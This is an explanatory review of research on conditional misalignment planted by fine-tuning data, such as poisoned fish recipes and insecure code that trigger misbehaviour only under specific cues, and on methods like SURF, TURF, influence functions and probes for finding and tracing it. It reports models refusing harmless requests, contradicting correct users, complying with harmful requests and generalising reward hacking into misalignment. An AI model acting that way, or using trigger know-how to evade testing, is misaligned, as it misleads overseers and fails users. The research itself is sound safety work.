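In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They varied the share of fish dishes from 10% to 30%, then asked the trained models eight general questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version.

GPT-4o trained on data with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. The team picked these three questions to illustrate the effect, so the rates don't represent an average. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of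 common misconceptions, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

The study's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but its appendix shows some at higher shares. GPT-4.1 gave some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

When Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same recipes, 5.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 17.8% with a sea-themed cue and to 25.3% with a sentence about cooking, even though four fifths of the recipes were safe. A tester who knew which recipes were poisonous might therefore have tried only the sea-themed cue, which had the weaker effect.

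Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which look nothing like code. They asked the models general questions with and without a coding prompt, an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The answers did not have to involve programming.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
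|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers with the coding prompt. For GPT-4o, raising the share from 20% to 90% increased the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, so diluting the bad data did little to reduce misalignment in the context where the model had learned to misbehave. The effect of the planted documents in the previous section also barely depended on how much clean text surrounded them.

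On some questions, more bad data meant less misbehaviour. When GPT-4o was offered a single wish with the coding prompt, its rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. The team trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. They have no explanation for the pattern. A tester who measured one question at one share could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the amount of bad data affects behaviour.

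Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. The team took models trained entirely on insecure code and gave them further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the prompt but far below the rates for the mixtures. In one model, the remaining misbehaviour was noticeable on only two of the eight questions. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester would need about 730 answers with the coding prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

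The study also qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model on insecure code is harmless when the users in the training data ask for that code. GPT-4.1 models trained on such data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like a teacher's request for class material. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Mixtures with 5% and 20% insecure code had no visible effect on Qwen2.5-7B, with or without the coding prompt, and even training it entirely on insecure code barely affected it.

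These fine-tuning sets were small and artificial. Every fish recipe was poisonous, and real collections are unlikely to divide so neatly. If a supplier's fish recipes were mostly safe, the safe ones would contradict the bad rule. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily.

Dubiński and colleagues cite more realistic evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, whose models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The exact rates in the fish and code experiments probably won't transfer to commercial models, but the gap between contexts can clearly occur outside toy datasets.

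### When every record is correct

Even when the training data contains no bad behaviour, a model can learn behaviour that is correct in one context and apply it where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on separate sets of 1,000 synthetic examples. One set contained advice to choose farm animals by sex for breeding, which is normal practice. Before training, 0.6% to 3.4% of the models' answers to questions about gender equality among people were misaligned. After training on this set, 29.2% to 51.1% were.

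A training set about sharing research data and code had a similar effect on questions about users' privacy. The rate of misbehaviour rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%. The researchers had generated the test questions to closely resemble the training examples, which makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. Adding examples from the affected subject reliably helped, but adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't.

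*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that commercial models have many failures of this general type. After pretraining, developers train a model on separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk that teaches programming also has typical vocabulary and formatting. The model may use these incidental features to decide when to write code, because the data rarely show it when not to.

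When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Researchers asked whether 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time the question began "Is it correct that" and never when it began "Is it true that". Haiku could plainly do the sum, so the wording must have triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Its training data aren't public, so outsiders can't confirm where the habit came from.

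### How SURF searches for failures

Such failures are hard to find by hand, because a tester would have to guess the wording that causes them. Murray and colleagues wrote a program called SURF that searches for them automatically. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers.

The tester first writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also starts with a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers had a language model extract these from the prompts in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The search then repeats the following steps:

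1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts per round in this way.
2. The target model answers each prompt, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
3. SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
4. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the saved prompts that have it, and draws attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

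For example, an attribute that appears in two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 70 has a weight of 160. SURF will draw it more than five times as often as an attribute that appears only in a prompt with a score of 30. The search therefore concentrates on combinations that have already caused trouble. Since each search tends to settle on one type of prompt, the researchers usually ran about 15 searches in parallel. The scores typically levelled off after 5 to 15 rounds, or between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts across 15 searches.

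The table shows the share of SURF's 75 final outputs for each model and behaviour that violated the rubric.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
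| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

These figures are a poor guide to how often users meet the failures. SURF searched thousands of prompts for bad answers and kept the worst, so 100% means it found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure doesn't prove a model is safe, because the search may have missed the wording that triggers the failure. Its attributes came from Tülu 3's data, which may lack cues that matter for other models. The commercial models date from late 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

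The failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. But the failures fell greatly when the researchers added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which are instructions the model reads before the conversation. A company that uses a model through its own software may therefore see different failures from someone who uses the developer's chat product.

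### How TURF links a failure to training data

A second program, TURF, looks for the training examples that may have caused a failure, so it needs access to the training data. It first has a language model write ten attributes for each training prompt and ten for each answer. It then converts each attribute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses k-means to group the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar attributes.

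TURF starts by identifying what is wrong with a bad answer. One language model lists ten attributes of the answer without access to the rubric, so that it doesn't just restate the rubric's complaint. A second model is given the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster appears among the matching examples. It then selects the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count as the suspected trigger.

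Tülu 3, for instance, sometimes wrote code just because a prompt used formal language. TURF found formal and elaborate wording in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from one programming dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that the Allen Institute had made other companies' models. The likely source was a set of 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity, out of about 940,000 training examples.

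Incidental features of a question can also affect test scores. The researchers reworded 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which usually have very short answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B barely changed. Adding mathematical markup to another set of problems led Tülu 3 to invent the output of software it couldn't run, because one of its maths datasets used that markup and software together.

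A high count in TURF shows only that a feature and a behaviour occur together. The count doesn't adjust for how common a feature is across the whole dataset, so a very common feature could rank highest without causing the behaviour. To establish a cause, someone has to change the data and retrain the model.

Murray and colleagues studied a model's habit of denying facts about inventions. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correctly reject the premise. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

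The researchers trained models with different numbers of these rejections and of similar questions about real inventions. Removing rejections and adding true examples each made the model less likely to deny true facts. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset reduced these denials further. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

All 250 answers were correct, so an auditor who checked them one by one would have found nothing to fix. But the slice was still faulty. It contained no true inventions, so the model learned to reject questions of that form.

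A second test involved a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part maths problems with a phrase expressing hope that they were correct. More than 100,000 training examples contain this phrase, and it appears in the answers to 93% of the prompts with that two-part format. When the researchers removed the phrase from all the training answers, the model never used it.

Some of the failures came from bad records. Tülu 3's training data include a short story as the response to a simple question about how to encourage a child to read, along with many similar cases. The trained model wrote unwanted fiction in about 8% of its answers to the researchers' simple example questions.

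The removal tests covered only supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The habits the researchers measured also appeared in all three model sizes, up to 405 billion parameters.

### What a single test average can hide

A test suite's average is a weighted sum over contexts, just as a dataset's overall error rate is a weighted sum over slices. If the suite leaves out a context, the model's behavior there doesn't affect the average, however bad it is.

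Suppose the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code gives misaligned answers only when the coding prompt is present. On a suite of 1,000 general questions without that prompt, its misalignment rate would be 0%. If ten of the questions included the prompt, the rate would be about 0.2%, and if half of them did, it would be about 11%. Because the overall rate depends so much on the mix of questions, describing the model well also requires the rate for each context.

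Asking the same question with and without a context, as in the recipe experiment, is more informative because the difference between the answers isolates the effect of the context. Testers should also vary the wording. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions. The harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

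It is hard to know which contexts to test. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the cues. In one of their experiments, they trained GPT-4.1 to take on a hidden persona while instructing it to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. The model later took on the persona even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester can use SURF to search without knowing the cue, but only for behaviours that someone has described, and the search is limited to the attributes in SURF's pool. The supplier knows which subjects and formats its training data contain, so a buyer could ask it for test results on each.

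## Can a harmful behaviour be traced to the records that caused it?

When a model misbehaves in a particular context, its developer will want to know which training records to fix. TURF can find features that often accompany a bad answer in the training data, but it can't show that they caused the answer. Data attribution addresses the question of cause more directly by estimating how much each training record contributed to a given behaviour.

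The ideal way to test a record's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Feldman and Zhang approximated this test with photographs. Every record would need its own test, and each test would take several training runs, because models trained on identical data differ slightly if they start from different random weights or see the records in a different order.

Retraining without each record in turn would still miss some harmful records. Suppose two near-identical records teach the model the same bad answer. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear harmless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging a record's effect over every possible subset of the other records. But *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing it exactly would take 2ⁿ training runs for n records,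 which is over a million runs for 20 records. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of removing each record alone and assume that these effects add up, which isn't true of the two near-identical records.

### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics into modern machine learning. The estimate multiplies three terms:

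I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training record, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and φ is a number measuring the behaviour, such as the probability that the model gives a certain harmful answer. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases.

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the record's loss. Training on the record pushes the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The middle term, H⁻¹, converts this push into the distance the weights would move. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. One record can move the weights a long way where this loss is nearly flat, but much less where it curves sharply, because the loss on the other records would rise quickly. The first term, ∇φ(θ), then gives the effect of that movement on the behaviour.

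Suppose a model has two weights that affect the behaviour equally, and one record pushes up the first weight as hard as another pushes up the second. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, the first record has an influence of 0.1 and the second 10. Without the Hessian, the two records would look equally important. A record of a rare case may be like the second record, because few other records constrain what the model learns from it.

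A positive influence means that the record strengthens the behaviour. Removing one of n records should change φ by about −I(z)/n.

The formula assumes that the change is tiny and that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang found that, for a simple model that classified handwritten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the results of removing records and retraining. Large neural networks meet these assumptions much less closely. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data.

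### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the tables replace about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. The method then corrects its estimate of how sharply the loss curves in the main directions.

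Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use EK-FAC for this purpose, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Repeatedly retraining such models was infeasible, so they checked their estimates against a theoretical substitute for retraining. Influence patterns varied significantly with model size, so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind the assistant whose answers they studied.

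Gradient similarity is simpler still, because it leaves out the Hessian and compares the record's gradient directly with the gradient of the behaviour. On one machine with eight GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run a version of it on a model with 72 billion parameters, but could run EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion.

They also measured how well several methods predict the results of real retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) 400 times and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on 50 test texts.

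| Method | What it uses | Correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few stages of the training run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is clearly the best of these, but it has to work backwards through the whole training run, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it to study the original training. Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters to find the tokens that contributed most to its answers about hazardous biology. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

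A correlation of 0.26 is too low to predict the effect of any particular change to the data. EK-FAC can still be useful if the records it ranks highest matter more than average as a group. Removal experiments test whether they do.

### From gradients to probes

Researchers usually use influence functions to find the records that made one particular answer more likely, but the results are often records that merely share words with it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single answer with a concept, such as malice, represented by a direction in the model's internal activations. It measures how much each record strengthened the model's activation along that direction. This changes only the first term of the formula, ∇φ(θ).

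In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training records about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence linked it to records about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which seem much more likely to have taught the model to be malicious.

The paper also explains why a probe, which scores texts along such a direction, can work as an attribution method. If one leaves out the Hessian and ignores how the weights connect the activations for a training record to those for a test prompt, what remains is how far the record pushes the model's activations towards the trait. A method called projection difference estimates this by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the recorded answer and measuring the difference along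 the probe. A cruder version, the vector filter, skips the subtraction and measures only how strongly the recorded answer expresses the trait.

These shortcuts save a lot of time. For 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds, and standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Concept Influence took about as long as standard influence functions.

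Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets that were half bad and half good, and retrained models after removing the records each method ranked highest. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The probes did well when the training data resembled the test questions. But when the bad data consisted of mistakes in maths problems and the behaviour was general malice, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The vector filter needs the least computation, but it is least reliable when the connection between the data and the behaviour is surprising, which is when people most need help finding it.

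They also tested the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Some of the drop in malice may come from using less data, since malice generally rose with the amount of training data.

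### Mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2

In most attribution studies, researchers plant the bad data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a harmful behaviour that arose in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, without anyone planting it. The model's developers released versions from before and after preference training. Both 7-billion-parameter versions refused plain harmful requests. When the request came with an instruction about length or style, the earlier version still refused, but the later one often complied. The effect was stronger in a 32-billion-parameter version.

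The preference data contained 378,000 pairs. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 generated answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. If a grader gives credit for following instructions, an answer that complies with a harmful request could easily get a higher grade than one that refuses.

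To build a probe, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that the earlier version refused and the later version answered. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the earlier version and subtracted its average activations on the refusal from its average activations on the harmful answer. The probe is the average of these 150 differences. Adding it to the earlier version's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when the extra instruction was present. The probe had therefore captured this specific behaviour, not just harmfulness in general.

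They then calculated a similar difference for each training pair, accepted answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In the top five pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the bottom five, the accepted answer refused and the rejected answer complied, so the dataset contained contradictory examples.

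The researchers changed the data in three ways, retrained the model each time, and tested it on 120 harmful prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

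The first two results are strong evidence that a small part of the data caused much of the harm, because the 30,000 pairs are only 8% of the total. The top-ranked pairs also look like label bias. Swapping the labels probably did better than removing the pairs because the swapped pairs then trained the model against the harmful behaviour.

However, some of these labels are a matter of judgement. One of the bottom five pairs rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme, which many people would call a mistake. Teaching a model to refuse more often can make it less useful. Removing or swapping pairs slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered the model's maths score.

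The 84% figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because this change probably removed much more data. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, dropping four of them would have removed about 37% of the pairs. The figure is also weak evidence against those four models in particular. The researchers chose the models with the largest share of their accepted answers among the top 3,000 pairs, but when they repeated this with four different rankings, each ranking gave a different set of four.

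They also compared the probe with two other ways to rank the pairs, LESS (a gradient similarity method) and GPT-5-mini as a judge.

| Method | How it ranks a pair | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Similarity to the probe's direction | About $30 |
| LESS | Similarity between gradients | About $320 |
| GPT-5-mini | How much more toxic the accepted answer is | $500 |

When the researchers removed or swapped 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced harmful answers the most. When they removed the smallest number they tested, LESS and GPT-5-mini did better. A developer who can remove only a few records might therefore prefer one of those two methods.

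The $30 also leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and collected 100 answers to each, with and without the extra instruction, from both versions of the model. GPT-5-mini then had to score all 3.2 million answers. It had scored about 756,000 answers for $500 to rank the training data, so at the same price per answer, scoring the 3.2 million would have cost about $2,100. The probe is still cheaper than LESS, which used the same 150 prompts. But the GPT-5-mini judge needs no example prompts, and may be the cheapest choice for a single investigation.

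The probe method doesn't work for every behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60,000 pairs from Olmo 3's preference data, with little effect on how often the model dropped a correct answer under pressure from the user.

### Bad records with unequal effects

Most of OLMo 2's preference data had little to do with the harmful behaviour, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, from the research group EleutherAI, examines a dataset in which every record is bad. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then gave it 44 unrelated questions, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, and retrained after removing a fifth of the data. For each test,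 they trained 12 models to average out random differences.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | About 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | About 47% |

EK-FAC evidently found real differences between the records, but removing the worst fifth reduced misalignment by only 5 percentage points. Attribution can't do much to repair a dataset that is bad throughout, because the remaining examples can teach the same behaviour. A random 5% of the data had been enough to match the full dataset, so the remaining four-fifths contained more than enough bad advice.

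The choice of records mattered more when the researchers kept only a small part of the data. Depending on which 5% they used, between 20% and 60% of the model's answers were misaligned. They also trained on only the top 1% of examples (about 59), repeated to keep the amount of training constant. This produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while the bottom 1% produced hardly any. The middle of the ranking was also informative, since misalignment generally rose from one tenth of the data to the next.

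A second experiment used equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

This is less surprising given that half of the examples were bad. Both methods could fill their 20% almost entirely with bad examples, and 96% of EK-FAC's selection was bad. The outcome then depended on which bad examples each method chose, which an AUC for telling bad from good doesn't measure. If only 1% of the examples had been bad, WildGuard's accuracy would probably have been a much bigger advantage.

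The researchers couldn't fully explain why some advice did more damage. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting examples with a rubric based on such qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them with EK-FAC. A human reviewer could therefore spot bad advice without knowing which examples do the most damage.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to explain the influence of each of 200 training pairs by breaking down how it changes the features a model uses to decide whether to refuse. Retraining without the pairs that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, their simplified account of the model's decisions is rough. On one set of harmful prompts, it predicted refusals correctly 67.3% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome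 would have scored 62.6%.

The most influential examples also differed between models. In the EleutherAI study, rankings of bad car advice by influence mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between different models, and some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Repeated training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing data from Olmo 3 generally worked less well with another model's ranking than with its own. A record that seriously damages one model may therefore have little effect on another.

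### Planted records and safe lookalikes

Some attribution methods have nearly perfect results on planted data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing (RepT). For each training record, RepT takes the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how they should change to produce the first token of the recorded answer. It does the same for the bad answer under investigation, then ranks the training records by their similarity to that answer on these measures.

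To test RepT, a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training records, researchers hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. At least 98% of the 100 records that RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for LESS and 6% to 23% for standard influence functions. On a model with 7 billion parameters, RepT took 0.37 hours, while influence functions took about 20. RepT can also highlight the relevant words in a record. When a model learned to give sodium's symbol for silver, RepT highlighted the wrong symbol in the training examples.

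These scores measure how many planted records a method finds, not whether removing them repairs the model. Planted records are also easier to find than ordinary mistakes, which are less uniform.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the search more realistic in *DATE-LM*. They first hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, they added examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Developers often include such examples in training data to make models safer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

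| Method | Ordinary conversations only | Safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods confused harmful answers with safe refusals of similar requests, while WildGuard was hardly affected. A developer who deleted the top-ranked records would lose many of the examples that teach the model to refuse, and might make it less safe. Preference pairs may partly avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share.

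Attribution was more useful for tracing false facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data so that a keyword search could not rely on matching words, and attribution methods generally found the relevant records better than the search did. Retraining models without the 30 records that LESS, an attribution method, ranked as most unsafe also made the models safer. No method was best at every task.

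### Confirming a cause

All of these methods need a description or examples of the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri first noticed the behaviour they studied in real conversations where the prompts had a very specific format. Developers can use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits, to screen data before training, but they still have to name the trait.

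Attribution also requires access to the training data, so a buyer who can only send prompts to a model can't do it. If the supplier shares the data but not the model, the buyer could rank the records with an open model instead. This is a weak substitute, because the EleutherAI study found poor agreement between models.

Confirming a ranking by retraining can cost far more than producing it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to confirm its attributions. That would cost about $14,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assumed for their GPUs.

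Even successful retraining confirms only that a group of records mattered. Some of the 30,000 pairs in OLMo 2 may have had no effect, and others may have mattered only in combination. The retraining result therefore justifies removing the group, but not blaming a particular record or the person who labelled it.

Different methods can also trace the same behaviour to different records. In most of the datasets that Kowal and colleagues tested, the rankings from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A supplier could, for example, pick a method whose results appear to clear a data source that a customer suspects. Retraining the model without that source would be a much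 more convincing defence.

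## When is there no small bad subset to remove?

Removing 8% of OLMo 2's preference pairs got rid of most of a harmful behaviour. A repair like that works only if the behaviour depends on a small part of the data, and sometimes it doesn't. Thousands of ordinary records may each contribute a little, or the model may have learned the behaviour at an earlier stage of training.

### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

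In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours from a version of Olmo 3 by filtering its fine-tuning data. The model used a lot of bold text, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical theories, leaned liberal, leaned towards the Chinese government's positions, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests. Few of these behaviours are harmful, but a developer would use the same method to try to remove a harmful one.

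To save computing time, the researchers fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with probes, a language-model judge, comparisons of activations, and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents (roughly 50) contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 top-ranked documents didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. A probe seemed to work for ethical theories, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on the other behaviours had also barely changed from before fine-tuning.

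Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it clearly more than random removal did, and the probe and the judge worked best.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although coding problems are an unlikely place to learn political opinions. The model used less bold text and was less likely to say that feelings are valid, and refusal didn't increase. When the researchers added the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began to refuse again.

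Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason about ordinary maths or code problems began to justify complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming the user had innocent reasons.

### Did the methods miss the right documents?

Removal can also fail because the ranking is poor. To check for this, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model developed emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

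| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge and the probe can evidently find bad examples of this kind. But they made up half of the data and all concerned one subject, so these examples were much easier to find than 50 documents in 25,000 would be. The check makes a general fault in the methods unlikely, but the judge and the probe could still have missed a small subset.

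Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their main result. The fine-tuning data may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the documents. Or the model may already have learned the behaviours in midtraining as part of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out.

The researchers lean towards the second explanation, and some evidence supports it. Olmo 3's midtraining data already included Tülu 3's data, which the developers later reused for fine-tuning. When the researchers started the midtrained model's answers with the word "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model without any further training, except that it didn't refuse more often. When they repeated the experiment on a model that had not been midtrained, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for talk of valid feelings.

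The experiment was small, and the fine-tuned model was a poor assistant. Only 49% of its responses scored above zero as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. Random removal could therefore lower a behaviour's score just by making the model a worse assistant, which makes it harder to tell whether targeted removal had any additional effect.

Readers of the study raised other objections. Rosser and Lee had deleted the bold markup from training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. One reader replied that Rosser and Lee had edited only coding documents, and that in a quick replication, deleting the markup from the right documents reduced the model's use of bold. The same reader found bold text in 69% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, compared with the 29% first reported, possibly because the questions were different. Another reader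 had seen a planted preference persist after every record that looked responsible for it was removed, and suspected that faint cues to a persona are spread throughout such text.

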